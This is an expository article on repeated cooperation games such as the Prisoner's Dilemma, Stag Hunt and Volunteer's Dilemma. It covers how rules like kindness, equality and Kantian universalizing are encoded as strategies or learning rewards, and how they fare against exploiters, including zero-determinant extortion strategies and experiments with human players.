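# How moral rules fare against exploiters in repeated cooperation games

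## Repeated games and how a moral rule becomes a way of playing

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One of its oldest subjects is cooperation, where two parties would both gain by helping each other, but each might gain still more by taking help and giving none. In a repeated game, the same parties meet again and again, and each can respond to what the other did before. Economists and biologists have long used such games to explain why selfish individuals cooperate. Philosophers and computer scientists also use them to study moral agents, which follow some rule about how to treat others, such as maximise everyone's welfare, act as you would want everyone to act, keep faith with those who keep faith with you, or be kind. Some of these agents do well with others like themselves but badly against a partner who takes their cooperation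 and returns none. How badly they do depends on the game, the partner and, more than one might expect, how someone has turned the rule into instructions for play.

### Three games

The best-known game of this kind is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), he wanted to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

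In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 (the reward, R). If both defect, each gets 1 (the punishment, P). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (the temptation, T) and the cooperator gets 0 (the sucker's payoff, S). A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

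That argument contains two separate motives to defect, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call greed and fear. Greed is present when exploiting a cooperator earns more points than cooperating with one (T > R). Fear is present when defecting against a defector earns more points than being the only cooperator (P > S). *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines them as the payoff differences T − R and P − S, and expressly sets aside any feeling the names suggest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, greed is 2 points and fear is 1.

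Rearranging the same four numbers gives two other games, each with only one of the motives.

| Payoff to a player when… | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Volunteer's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate (R) | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| only the partner defects (S) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| only the player defects (T) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| both defect (P) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Motive to defect | greed and fear | fear | greed |

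In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Nobody gains by deserting a partner who is sure to hunt stag, so the reason to hunt hare is doubt about the partner rather than greed. With these payoffs, a player who thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability p expects 5p from hunting stag and 1 + 2p from hunting hare, so hunting stag has the higher expected payoff when p is above one third.

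The Volunteer's Dilemma models a job that one person can do for everybody, such as being the first student to speak in a silent class. Each player would rather the other did it, but if neither does, both get the worst result. A player therefore does better to defect against a volunteer and to volunteer against a defector. The game has two versions. In the strict one, a volunteer gets R whatever the other player does, so a second volunteer gets less than a defector would, without helping the first. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer’s Dilemma* (Krueger, Ullrich and Chen, 2016) tested this version on more than a thousand people. The version in the table is the game of Chicken, where a lone volunteer gets less than each of two volunteers. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) uses a matrix of this type,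 in which two volunteers get 4 each, while a defector gets 5 and a lone volunteer 2. The second volunteer raises the total from 7 to 8. With the numbers in the table, the total is 6 either way, and the second volunteer only evens out the shares. An agent that cares about totals can therefore behave differently in two games with the same name.

### Repetition, strategies and equilibrium

If both players know which round is the last, repetition encourages cooperation less than it seems to. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in the last round, so the prospect of that round gives neither a reason to cooperate in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Most work therefore uses games with no known last round, in which another round follows each one with a fixed continuation probability δ. At δ = 0.9 a game lasts ten rounds on average, so a steady 3 points a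 round is worth 30 in expectation. One can also read δ as patience, the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the mathematics is nearly the same.

A strategy in a repeated game is a complete plan that gives a first move and a reply to every history that could follow. After three rounds there are 64 possible histories, so the strategies people study are mostly short rules. "Always defect" ignores the history. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when neither player could do better by switching strategies while the partner's stays the same. Subgame perfection is a stricter standard that requires this to hold after every possible history, which rules out threats that a player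 would not want to carry out.

Repetition lets selfish players cooperate because defecting now can lower their later payoffs. If both play grim trigger at δ = 0.9, cooperating throughout is worth 30. A player who defects now collects 5 and then 1 in every later round, an expected total of 5 + 9 = 14, so neither player gains by defecting. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, give the general condition, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which makes the threshold one half here. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, and so are many pairs of strategies with unequal payoffs. Suppose Row always cooperates while Column defects every second round, with permanent mutual defection as the penalty if either deviates. Row averages about 1.5 points a round and Column about 4. Row still does better by accepting this pattern than by refusing. Even at the start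 of a round in which Column will defect, accepting is worth about 14.2 and refusing is worth 10. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they knew it long before anyone published it. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a strong form in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986). They showed that when two players are sufficiently patient, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the security level, the amount a player can guarantee whatever the other does (here 1).

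Whether players in a repeated game cooperate, and whether they do so fairly, depends on their strategies. A moral rule can supply a strategy in several ways.

### One rule, three encodings

A designer can write the rule "be kind" as a fixed strategy, as a preference that determines how a player acts, or as a reward from which a machine learns to play.

Kindness, as a strategy, means cooperating in every round, whatever the partner has done. A kind player behaves the same way in all three games because the payoffs don't affect its choices. Anyone can work out its score against a given partner by hand.

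As a preference, kindness means caring about the partner's payoff. Economists usually model it with an altruist, who maximises their own payoff plus a weight α times the partner's. Nothing in that formula mentions cooperation. One has to derive the moves, and the result can be surprising. Set α at one half, so that a point for the partner counts half as much as a point for oneself, and go back to the Prisoner's Dilemma:

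| The altruist's utility (α = ½) | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist cooperates | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 |
| Altruist defects | 5 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

This altruist defects on cooperators and cooperates with defectors. By cooperating with a defector, the altruist loses 1 point and the partner gains 4, which count as 2 at half weight. By cooperating with a cooperator, the altruist gives up 2 points and the partner gains 3, which count as only 1.5. Against a partner who makes the same move in every round, the altruist will go on like this for the whole game. When two such altruists meet once, their concern for each other turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a game of Chicken, where each would rather defect while the other cooperates. With a full weight of α = 1, the altruist cooperates with everyone, as the fixed strategy does. The behaviour also changes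 with the game. In the Stag Hunt, the half-weight altruist prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and is indifferent when facing a defector (1.5 either way).

The third encoding comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out moves, receives a numerical reward after each and gradually favours the moves that have led to more reward. A moral reward scores moves by a moral standard instead of by the game's payoffs. Tennant and colleagues encode kindness as a reward of 5 whenever the learner cooperates and 0 when it defects. This learner should end up cooperating with everybody, as the fixed strategy does from the start, but it has to learn to do so. In their set-up, the learner starts by moving entirely at random, and the share of random moves then falls steadily to zero. If that decline lasts the whole run of 10,000 rounds, random moves alone make the "kind" agent defect about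 2,500 times, mostly early on, when a partner that is also learning is forming its own habits. The choice of reward matters as well. The half-weight altruist's utility is just as natural a reading of kindness, but if it were the reward, defecting against a partner who always cooperates would score 5 and cooperating only 4.5, so a successful learner would learn to defect.

Of three agents given nominally the same rule, one can therefore cooperate with a steady cooperator from the first round, another can defect throughout, and a third can defect often at first and then settle into cooperation. The encodings also require different kinds of evidence. If the rule is encoded as a fixed strategy, its results can be worked out with arithmetic alone. If it is encoded as a preference, one has to make assumptions about what the agent believes and which equilibrium the players reach. If it is encoded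 as a reward, one usually has to run the experiment, and the result depends on the training set-up as much as on the rule.

### What the labels cover, and what they leave out

"Deontological" is the label most likely to cause confusion. In moral philosophy, it describes theories that judge an act by whether it follows duties or rules, not by its results. Immanuel Kant's theory is the standard example. Economists and machine-learning researchers have both borrowed the word, but they use it for different things.

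In economics, the idea is associated with an agent called *Homo moralis*, who gives some weight to the payoff that would result if others acted the same way. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) gives the current definition, in which the agent's utility is the payoff it would expect if each other player switched to the agent's strategy with probability κ. At κ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at κ = 1 its preferences are what the paper calls purely Kantian. Alger and Weibull describe this morality as "partly deontological" and contrast it with altruism, which they class as purely consequentialist. The Stockholm School of Economics' web page on the research, *Homo Moralis*, also links the universalizing component to Kant's categorical imperative, the command to act only on a principle that one could will as a universal law.

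The "deontological" agent of Tennant and colleagues follows a norm of conditional cooperation. It loses points whenever it defects against someone who has just cooperated. This norm does not involve universalizing. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fully universalizing agent compares a payoff of 3 if everyone cooperates with 1 if everyone defects, and cooperates regardless of its partner's record. The conditional norm also calls for cooperation with a partner who has just cooperated, but it permits either move against one who has just defected. A finding that "deontological agents are exploitable" could therefore be true of one agent and false of the other, so it is safer to name the rule than the school of ethics. The virtue labels are also imprecise, since the same paper counts the kindness reward as a virtue although it is formally a rule about one type of act, with no reference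 to character.

None of these agents comes close to implementing a full moral theory. Tennant and colleagues call theirs "very simplified". Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, accepts that such agents embody only a thin version of each ethical approach. He defends this on the grounds that the ethics belongs to the designer and that what people need from a machine now is acceptable behaviour. This is a fair starting point for studying exploitation, since an exploiter responds to what an agent does and not to why it does it. The simplification becomes a problem when someone infers from an agent's losses that the moral theory is at fault.

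Turning consequentialism into a strategy mainly loses the distinction between a standard for judging acts and a procedure for choosing them. Bench-Capon points out that Jeremy Bentham did not expect anyone to calculate the consequences before every decision. A consequentialist may well conclude that a firmer habit, such as refusing to reward free riders, does more good than case-by-case generosity. Bench-Capon's example is the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. Giving the grasshopper food in winter saves its life but also condones its idle summer, so a utilitarian who judges general practices may answer differently from one who judges the single gift. The payoff table also leaves out third parties, including those an exploiter meets after being helped.

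Kant's ethics loses its motive when it is turned into a way of playing. An agent that cooperates because a designer penalised defection has not discovered the rule and does not follow it for the sake of the moral law. An agent with *Homo moralis* preferences still universalizes, imagining that others act as it does, but it evaluates that imagined world by its own payoff. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) observes that if this payoff is money, the preference is still about outcomes. That fits poorly with Kant's ethics, which does not base an action's moral worth on its outcome.

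Virtue ethics probably fares worst. Its central capacity is practical wisdom, the ability to recognise different kinds of moral reason in a situation and judge which should prevail. The closest equivalent in Tennant and colleagues' work is an agent whose reward is half equality and half kindness. A person with practical wisdom would distinguish a friend who slipped once from a stranger who has defected five hundred times in a row, but the agent's weights stay the same for both.

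## What it means to be exploited

A player exploits a partner by defecting, always or occasionally, and gaining from it while the partner keeps cooperating. There are at least five ways to measure how badly a rule fares against such players, and a strategy can look safe by one measure and helpless by another.

### Five measures

1. The sucker rate is the share of rounds in which a player receives the sucker's payoff, S.
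2. The security shortfall is the amount by which a player's average falls below its security level of 1 point a round.
3. The deficit is the amount by which a player earns less than its opponent in the same match.
4. The best-reply loss is the deficit against one particular opponent, who knows the player's strategy and chooses whatever reply earns that opponent the most.
5. Invadability is whether a few exploiters, placed in a population that all follows the strategy, would earn more than the residents and spread.

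The sucker rate, the security shortfall and the deficit depend on the opponent in a particular match, while the best-reply loss and invadability are properties of the strategy itself. The table gives expected totals at δ = 0.9, where one point per round adds up to 10.

| | Always cooperate | Tit for tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds at S against a constant defector | all | the first | none |
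| Own total against a constant defector (security level 10) | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| The constant defector's total | 50 | 14 | 10 |
| Best reply to the strategy | always defect | always cooperate | always defect |
| Best-reply loss | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Can constant defectors invade? | yes | no | they find nothing to exploit |
| Total when it meets itself | 30 | 30 | 10 |

An agent that always defects never receives S, never drops below its security level and never trails its opponent. But it earns only 10 against another defector, where two cooperators would earn 30, so a designer who wanted only to avoid exploitation would end up with an agent that misses most of the gains from cooperation.

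Tit for tat has a worse win-loss record but earns many more points. Scores in a round differ only when one player cooperates and the other defects, and the gap is then always T − S, or 5 points. Once tit for tat has received S, it defects until the opponent cooperates, and in that round it wins the 5 points back. It can therefore never fall more than 5 points behind, and because it never defects first, it can't get ahead. Every match ends in a draw or a loss by exactly 5 points. Against a constant defector, tit for tat finishes one point below its security level, with 9 instead of 10. But as with grim trigger, an opponent trying to score points does better by cooperating, so tit for tat's best-reply loss is zero even though its deficit is not.

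Constant defectors can't directly invade a population of tit for tat players. But unconditional cooperators do as well as tit for tat players there and may become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) describe this route in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, along with a similar route out of universal defection. A strategy that defects first and then copies its opponent's previous move does as well among defectors as they do, and once it is common, more cooperative strategies can take over.

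Unconditional cooperation does badly on all five measures against a constant defector. The measures give different results when the exploiter is more moderate and leaves the partner some reason to carry on.

### How extortion works

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player who remembers only the last round can force the two players' long-run average scores into a fixed relation, whatever the opponent does. They called the strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant in the proof that the player's choice of strategy sets to zero. An extortion strategy is one that enforces

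s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P),

where s_X is the extorter's average, s_Y the partner's, and χ (the Greek letter chi) the extortion factor. With χ = 3, the extorter's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff is always three times the partner's.

The extorter guarantees a relationship between both players' scores by choosing four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In Press and Dyson's example for χ = 3, the extorter cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the partner defected, 7/26 after only the extorter defected, and 0 after both defected.

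Hilbe and colleagues' review gives a simpler derivation than the original one. Over a long game, the extorter must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, give or take one. Write v_CC, v_CD, v_DC and v_DD for the shares of rounds with each outcome, putting the extorter's move first. Switches to defection happen at the rate on the left, and switches back at the rate on the right:

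(2/13)v_CC + (1/2)v_CD = (7/26)v_DC.

Multiplying by 26 gives 4v_CC + 13v_CD = 7v_DC. The partner's behaviour affects all three shares, but the equation holds whatever the partner does because it only counts the extorter's own changes of move.

The extorter's surplus over P = 1 is 2v_CC − v_CD + 4v_DC, and the partner's is 2v_CC + 4v_CD − v_DC. Rounds of mutual defection add nothing to either. Setting the first expression equal to three times the second and collecting terms gives 4v_CC + 13v_CD = 7v_DC again. The four probabilities therefore make the count of switches and the extortion relation the same equation.

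For any other factor χ, the probabilities are 1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4) and 0, where φ is a positive number no larger than 1/(4χ + 1). The example above uses φ = 1/26. Setting χ = 1 and φ = 1/5 gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which is tit for tat's rule for every round after the first, so tit for tat is the fair member of this family.

An unconditional cooperator never defects, so v_CD and v_DD are zero and 4v_CC = 7v_DC. The extorter therefore cooperates in 7/11 of rounds and defects in 4/11. It averages 41/11 (about 3.73) per round, and its victim averages 21/11 (about 1.91). Their surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91, which is the intended three-to-one ratio.

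This victim has no security shortfall, since it earns nearly twice what it could guarantee by defecting. A designer who checked only that figure would judge the victim safe. But it is exploited in any ordinary sense of the word, because it receives S in more than a third of rounds and trails the extorter by 1.82 points a round, while the extorter gets more than the 3 points a round that mutual cooperation would have given it. The security level measures whether a player would have done better to stay out of the relationship altogether, and many exploited parties would not have.

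An unconditional cooperator does better against an extorter than against a constant defector, which would score 5 points a round and leave it nothing. Extortion makes sense against partners who might stop cooperating, but that possibility also limits it. As χ grows, the extorter's best score approaches 13/3 (about 4.33), while the partner's best score falls towards 1, where cooperating is no better than refusing.

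Other zero-determinant strategies enforce different relations. An equalizer fixes the opponent's score. For example, a player who cooperates with probability 3/4 after mutual cooperation, 1/4 after being the only cooperator, 1/2 after being the only defector and 1/4 after mutual defection holds the opponent to exactly 2 points a round, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson showed that a player can set the opponent's score anywhere from P to R this way but can't set its own. A generous strategy reverses extortion by enforcing R − s_X = χ(R − s_Y), so that whenever the pair falls short of full cooperation, the generous player bears more of the loss.

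### Enforcement in games that end

Press and Dyson's relation holds between average payoffs in an endless game. When a match may stop after any round, a player can at best enforce a relation between expected payoffs, averaged over the random moves and the random length of the match. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, worked out exactly which of these relations a player can enforce and how high δ must be for each. They found that if a strategy with any length of memory can enforce a relation, so can one that remembers only the opponent's last move and the player's own probability of cooperating in that round.

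For extortion with the payoffs used here, the lowest workable δ is (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1). Threefold extortion (χ = 3) needs a δ of at least 9/13, about 0.69, so it is feasible at δ = 0.9, with slightly different probabilities and the same averages of 3.73 and 1.91 against an unconditional cooperator. Milder extortion requires a higher δ, about 0.86 for χ = 1.5. An extorter has to open with a defection, which puts it 5 points ahead of a cooperative partner, and a short match has too few rounds to reduce that lead to a modest ratio. At χ = 1 the threshold reaches 1, which agrees with Dimou and McAvoy's result that tit for tat enforces equal payoffs only when the horizon is infinite.

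### Giving in and refusing

Suppose the extorter never changes its strategy. If the partner always defects, the extorter ends up defecting too, because it never cooperates after mutual defection, and both get 1. Always cooperating earns the partner 1.91, the most that any reply can earn. Every change that raises the partner's score raises the extorter's by three times as much. A selfish learner, which adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own score, therefore tends towards full cooperation.

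Press and Dyson simulated an extorter with χ = 5 against a learner that repeatedly made small changes to its strategy in a direction that raised its own score. They ran ten versions, which differed in how easily each part of the learner's strategy could change. In all ten, the learner ended up cooperating fully, and the extorter scored 3.94 to the learner's 1.59. They had no general proof that a learner must always end up cooperating fully.

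A partner who permanently refuses to give in to an extorter with χ = 3 forgoes 0.91 points a round, and the extorter forgoes 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusing benefits the partner only if it changes the extorter's behaviour. At δ = 0.9, a partner who gives in from the start can expect about 19.1 points. If refusing for seven rounds wins mutual cooperation from then on, the partner can expect 19.6, but if it takes eight rounds, only 18.6. So a partner has reason to hold out for a while against somebody who may relent, but not against an extorter who has fixed the strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch".

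### People against extorters

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, converted at ten cents a point to 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0 euros. Some students played against an extorter with χ = 3 or a milder one with χ = 1.5, and others played against one of two generous programs with the same two ratios. Against any of the four programs, a student could earn the most by always cooperating.

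The extorters earned more than the students they played against, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs did. The stronger extorter averaged 0.192 euros a round and the milder one 0.208, while the generous programs averaged 0.235 and 0.237. The generous programs earned more because students cooperated with them in 67.7% of rounds, compared with 34.2% against extorters. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter refused to cooperate at all, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous program. A student who cooperated 10% less often against the stronger extorter lost about 0.011 euros a round, while the extorter lost 0.029.

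The students may have failed to work out what paid best. The researchers doubt this, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating, yet students learned to cooperate with them. Against a generous partner, full cooperation brings both the highest income and equal shares. Against an extorter, the student has to choose between the two, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Habit may also have contributed. Students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 22.0% otherwise, and an extorter defects often enough to provoke frequent retaliation from anyone who plays that way.

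A larger experiment reversed the result when students knew they were facing a computer and played a long game. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) recruited 256 students and tested the stronger extorter and the more generous program from the earlier study. They varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether students knew that their opponent was a computer. When students did not know, the generous program again earned more, and its advantage was larger over 500 rounds than over 60. When they knew and played 500 rounds, the extorter averaged 2.943 points and the generous program 2.263. Cooperation with the extorter rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred, and over the final 60 rounds the extorter averaged 3.127 points, more than mutual cooperation yields. When students knew but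 played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same.

People, then, do give in to extortion once they have had time to learn and they know their opponent is a machine. This could be because punishing a program seems pointless, or because unfair treatment by a program offends people less. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would also give in to a human who rigidly followed a fixed strategy.

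In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had students play each other for 49 rounds. Some pairs were offered a 10-euro bonus for earning at least 10% more than the partner, open to only one player in some pairs and to either player in others. Without a bonus, students cooperated 55% of the time and the researchers found no sign of extortion, though nine players fitted the generous pattern. With a bonus, cooperation fell to 35% and some of the winners' scores followed the extortionate pattern. Their partners often retaliated by defecting, but these players did not soften. Not counting the bonus, they earned less than the generous players had, so extortion was profitable only because of the bonus. The evidence of extortion is indirect, however, because Becks and Milinski inferred it from how the two scores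 moved together in a selected group of players. When either player could win the bonus, the fit was only approximate.

Extortion without a bonus did appear in a different game. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a repeated trust game in which only one of the two roles has a temptation to exploit. Players in that role met a new partner each round. If the partner could see only their last move, none of them averaged more than the mutual-cooperation payoff of 4. If the partner could see how often they had cooperated so far, 34% averaged more than 4 when choosing round by round, and 59% when they had to commit to a strategy in advance. A partner who sees only a single defection can't tell a player who cooperates three times in four from a habitual defector. A partner who sees how often the player has cooperated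 can tolerate the first and punish the second, so a player can profit from keeping a reputation for cooperating three times in four. Better information about a player's past therefore made moderate exploitation sustainable in this game, although such information is usually thought to protect against exploitation.

Power has a similar effect. Hilbe and colleagues' 2018 review describes an experiment in which one randomly chosen player could replace a partner every ten rounds, and the replaced partner then could not earn anything for a while. Players with this power learned to get others to cooperate while cooperating much less themselves.

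### Partners and rivals

The deficit and the best-reply loss correspond to two different aims a player can have. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, define a competitive strategy, or rival, as one that never earns less than any opponent it faces, so it never has a deficit. A partner strategy never defects first, and any opponent who pushes the partner's average payoff below R also averages less than R. An opponent can outscore a partner only by earning less than cooperation would have brought, so an opponent's best reply gives both players R and the best-reply loss is zero.

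Always defecting and extortion are rival strategies. Tit for tat is a partner when δ is above 2/3, given the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Unconditional cooperation is neither, since an opponent can outscore it and profit by doing so. A strategy that responds to defection is not necessarily a partner. Win-stay, lose-shift, one of the more successful strategies in evolutionary simulations, repeats its move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. Against a constant defector it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector's payoffs alternate between 5 and 1. At δ = 0.9 the defector earns about 31.1, slightly more than the 30 from cooperating, while win-stay, lose-shift earns 4.7. With a slightly lower temptation payoff, win-stay, lose-shift would be a partner.

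If a match can end, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival, because a partner must never be the first to defect and a rival must never be the first to cooperate. A constant defector would gain 5 points from a rival's first cooperation and never give them back. Two rivals therefore defect throughout and get 1 point each per round. This includes extorters, and *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games (2012)* identifies it as their weakness in a population, because as they spread they meet each other more often and earn no surplus when they do. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (2013)* finds that generous zero-determinant strategies, which never outscore an opponent, replace extorters in all but the smallest populations.

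In an endless game where only long-run averages count, a loss on the opening move does not affect the result, so the two aims become compatible. Tit for tat achieves both. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) used exhaustive enumeration to find other strategies that do, including CAPRI, whose five rules are to cooperate, accept punishment, punish, recover and otherwise defect.

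## Rules drawn from virtues: kindness and equality

The simplest form of kindness is to cooperate with anyone, whatever they have done, but a player who follows this rule gives exploiters whatever they want. The simplest form of fairness is to keep one's own payoff equal to the partner's. Two players who care only about equality may defect on each other for the whole game, since their payoffs stay equal and neither has a reason to stop.

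### Kindness to everyone

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to a kind player is to defect every time, which leaves the kind player with nothing. Each defection against a kind player brings 2 extra points and doesn't reduce later payoffs. A defection against tit for tat also brings 2 extra points, but the opponent must then accept 0 in the next round to restore cooperation. At δ = 0.9, a game against tit for tat is worth 29.3 to the opponent with one defection at the start and 30 with none. An opponent who tries both moves will therefore learn to defect against the kind player and cooperate with tit for tat.

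The outcome also depends on whether opponents know the rule in advance. A cautious stranger might play tit for tat against a kind player, who would then earn 30 points. Once the stranger knows that the player is kind, those points are at risk. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) points out that players with exploitable strategies can lose a lot when others know what they will do, but a player whose strategy is best met with full cooperation may be glad to have it known.

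Axelrod also considers unconditional cooperation as a moral rule. The Golden Rule, to treat others as you would have them treat you, seems to require it, since everyone wants the other player to cooperate. He objects that turning the other cheek gives the other player an incentive to exploit you, and that successful exploiters go on to meet innocent third parties. Suppose someone gets used to defecting against a kind player and then defects throughout a match with a tit for tat player. The tit for tat player earns 9 points and the defector earns 14, but each would have earned 30 if both had cooperated.

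### When kindness works

The payoff a player gives up by being kind depends on the game. The table shows expected totals at δ = 0.9, using the payoffs given earlier for each game.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Volunteer's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A selfish partner's best reply to a kind player | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Kind player's total against that reply | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Selfish partner's total | 50 | 50 | 50 |
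| Kind player's total against a constant defector | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| What the kind player would get by defecting too | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Kindness works best in the Stag Hunt, because a player who is known to be kind removes the doubt that makes a partner hunt hare. A partner who hunts hare anyway leaves the kind player with nothing, but also gives up 2 points a round. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a selfish partner will let the kind player do all the volunteering. This is unfair, but if the partner will never volunteer, the kind player would do worse by refusing.

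Kindness also works well with partners who reciprocate, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A kind player and a tit for tat player cooperate throughout and earn 30 points each. If the tit for tat player defects once by accident, the kind player keeps cooperating, and mutual cooperation resumes in the next round. Counting from the mistake, the kind player can expect 27 points. A second tit for tat player in the same position would retaliate, the two would take turns defecting, and the second player could expect only 23.7.

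On another view, a kind person helps without expecting a return, so a low score doesn't show that they have failed. The Ethical Spectacle's *An Ethic Based on the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) calls tit for tat the soundest and even the most ethical strategy, but acknowledges that it conflicts with the New Testament's teaching on turning the other cheek. In the essayist's childhood, people used "tit for tat" to sneer at childish retaliation, and the lesson was to rise above the other person's behaviour.

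This is a good answer as far as the kind player's own losses go. People often admire those who knowingly give more than they get. But it doesn't answer Axelrod's point about third parties. Someone who is kind for other people's sake has reason to care if a partner learns from that kindness to mistreat the next person.

### Equality

The equality reward that Tennant and colleagues gave one of their learning agents is

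1 − |own payoff − other's payoff| / (own payoff + other's payoff).

The fraction is the gap between the two payoffs divided by their sum. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here give the following fractions for the four outcomes.

| Outcome | Own payoff, other's payoff | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 1 − 0/6 = 1 |
| Only the partner defects | 0, 5 | 1 − 5/5 = 0 |
| Only the agent defects | 5, 0 | 1 − 5/5 = 0 |
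| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 − 0/2 = 1 |

An agent with this reward does best by making the same move as its partner. It defends itself against a constant defector by defecting, which earns it 10 points, its security level. It cooperates with a constant cooperator, because exploiting one would score 0.

However, an equality agent has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, since both give it an equality reward of 1. Two equality agents who expect each other to defect will keep defecting, earning 1 point each per round when they could have earned 3. If either cooperates alone, its equality reward drops to 0. A patient equality agent would also choose permanent mutual defection against the threefold extorter described earlier, even though cooperating would earn it 0.91 more points per round.

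The defence also has a gap, because players move at the same time and the agent has to predict its partner's move in order to match it. If the partner cooperates at random with probability p, cooperating has an expected equality of p and defecting has 1 − p, so the agent cooperates whenever p is above one half. A partner who cooperates in a random 60% of rounds can therefore keep the agent cooperating all the time. The partner then averages 3.8 points a round, more than it would get from mutual cooperation, and the agent averages 1.8.

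The formula's result also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Tennant and colleagues use payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in their Prisoner's Dilemma, so one-sided defection scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 instead of 0, although the order of the outcomes is the same. In the Volunteer's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, mutual defection gives both players 0, so the formula divides zero by zero and a designer would have to choose a value for that case.

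Equality can be measured round by round or over the whole match. Two players who take turns defecting score 0 for equality in every round, but their totals stay close. An agent that measured equality by totals would try to win back the 5 points after each defection it suffered, much as tit for tat does.

### Mixing kindness and equality

An obvious remedy is to combine the two rewards, so that kindness supplies a reason to cooperate and equality supplies a defence. Tennant and colleagues did this with an agent whose reward is β times the equality score, plus 1 − β whenever it cooperates. With β = 0.6 and the payoffs used here, the agent's rewards are:

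| The mixed agent's reward (β = 0.6) | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | 0.4 |
| Agent defects | 0 | 0.6 |

Mixing the virtues repairs the main fault of each. The agent now prefers mutual cooperation (1) to mutual defection (0.6), and it defects against a partner it expects to defect (0.6 versus 0.4). In effect, the mixture turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Two such agents can still get stuck in mutual defection if each expects the other to defect, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

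The repair depends heavily on the weights. Below β = 0.5, the reward for kindness outweighs the reward for equality, and the agent cooperates with constant defectors. With Tennant and colleagues' payoffs the threshold is 0.625 instead, so their main version, which used equal weights, could be exploited. When they varied the weight against a selfish learner, only values above 0.8 protected the agent, and at those values it behaved much like a pure equality agent. The threshold was probably higher in this test because the partner moves at random early in training. Against random moves, the expected equality is the same whether the agent cooperates or defects, so even a small reward for kindness tips it towards cooperating.

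*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) criticises composite rewards in general for this sensitivity to scale, since different moral considerations usually have no common unit. For example, if a designer left the kindness reward at 5 points instead of scaling it down to 1, the dividing line with the payoffs used here would move from 0.5 to about 0.83.

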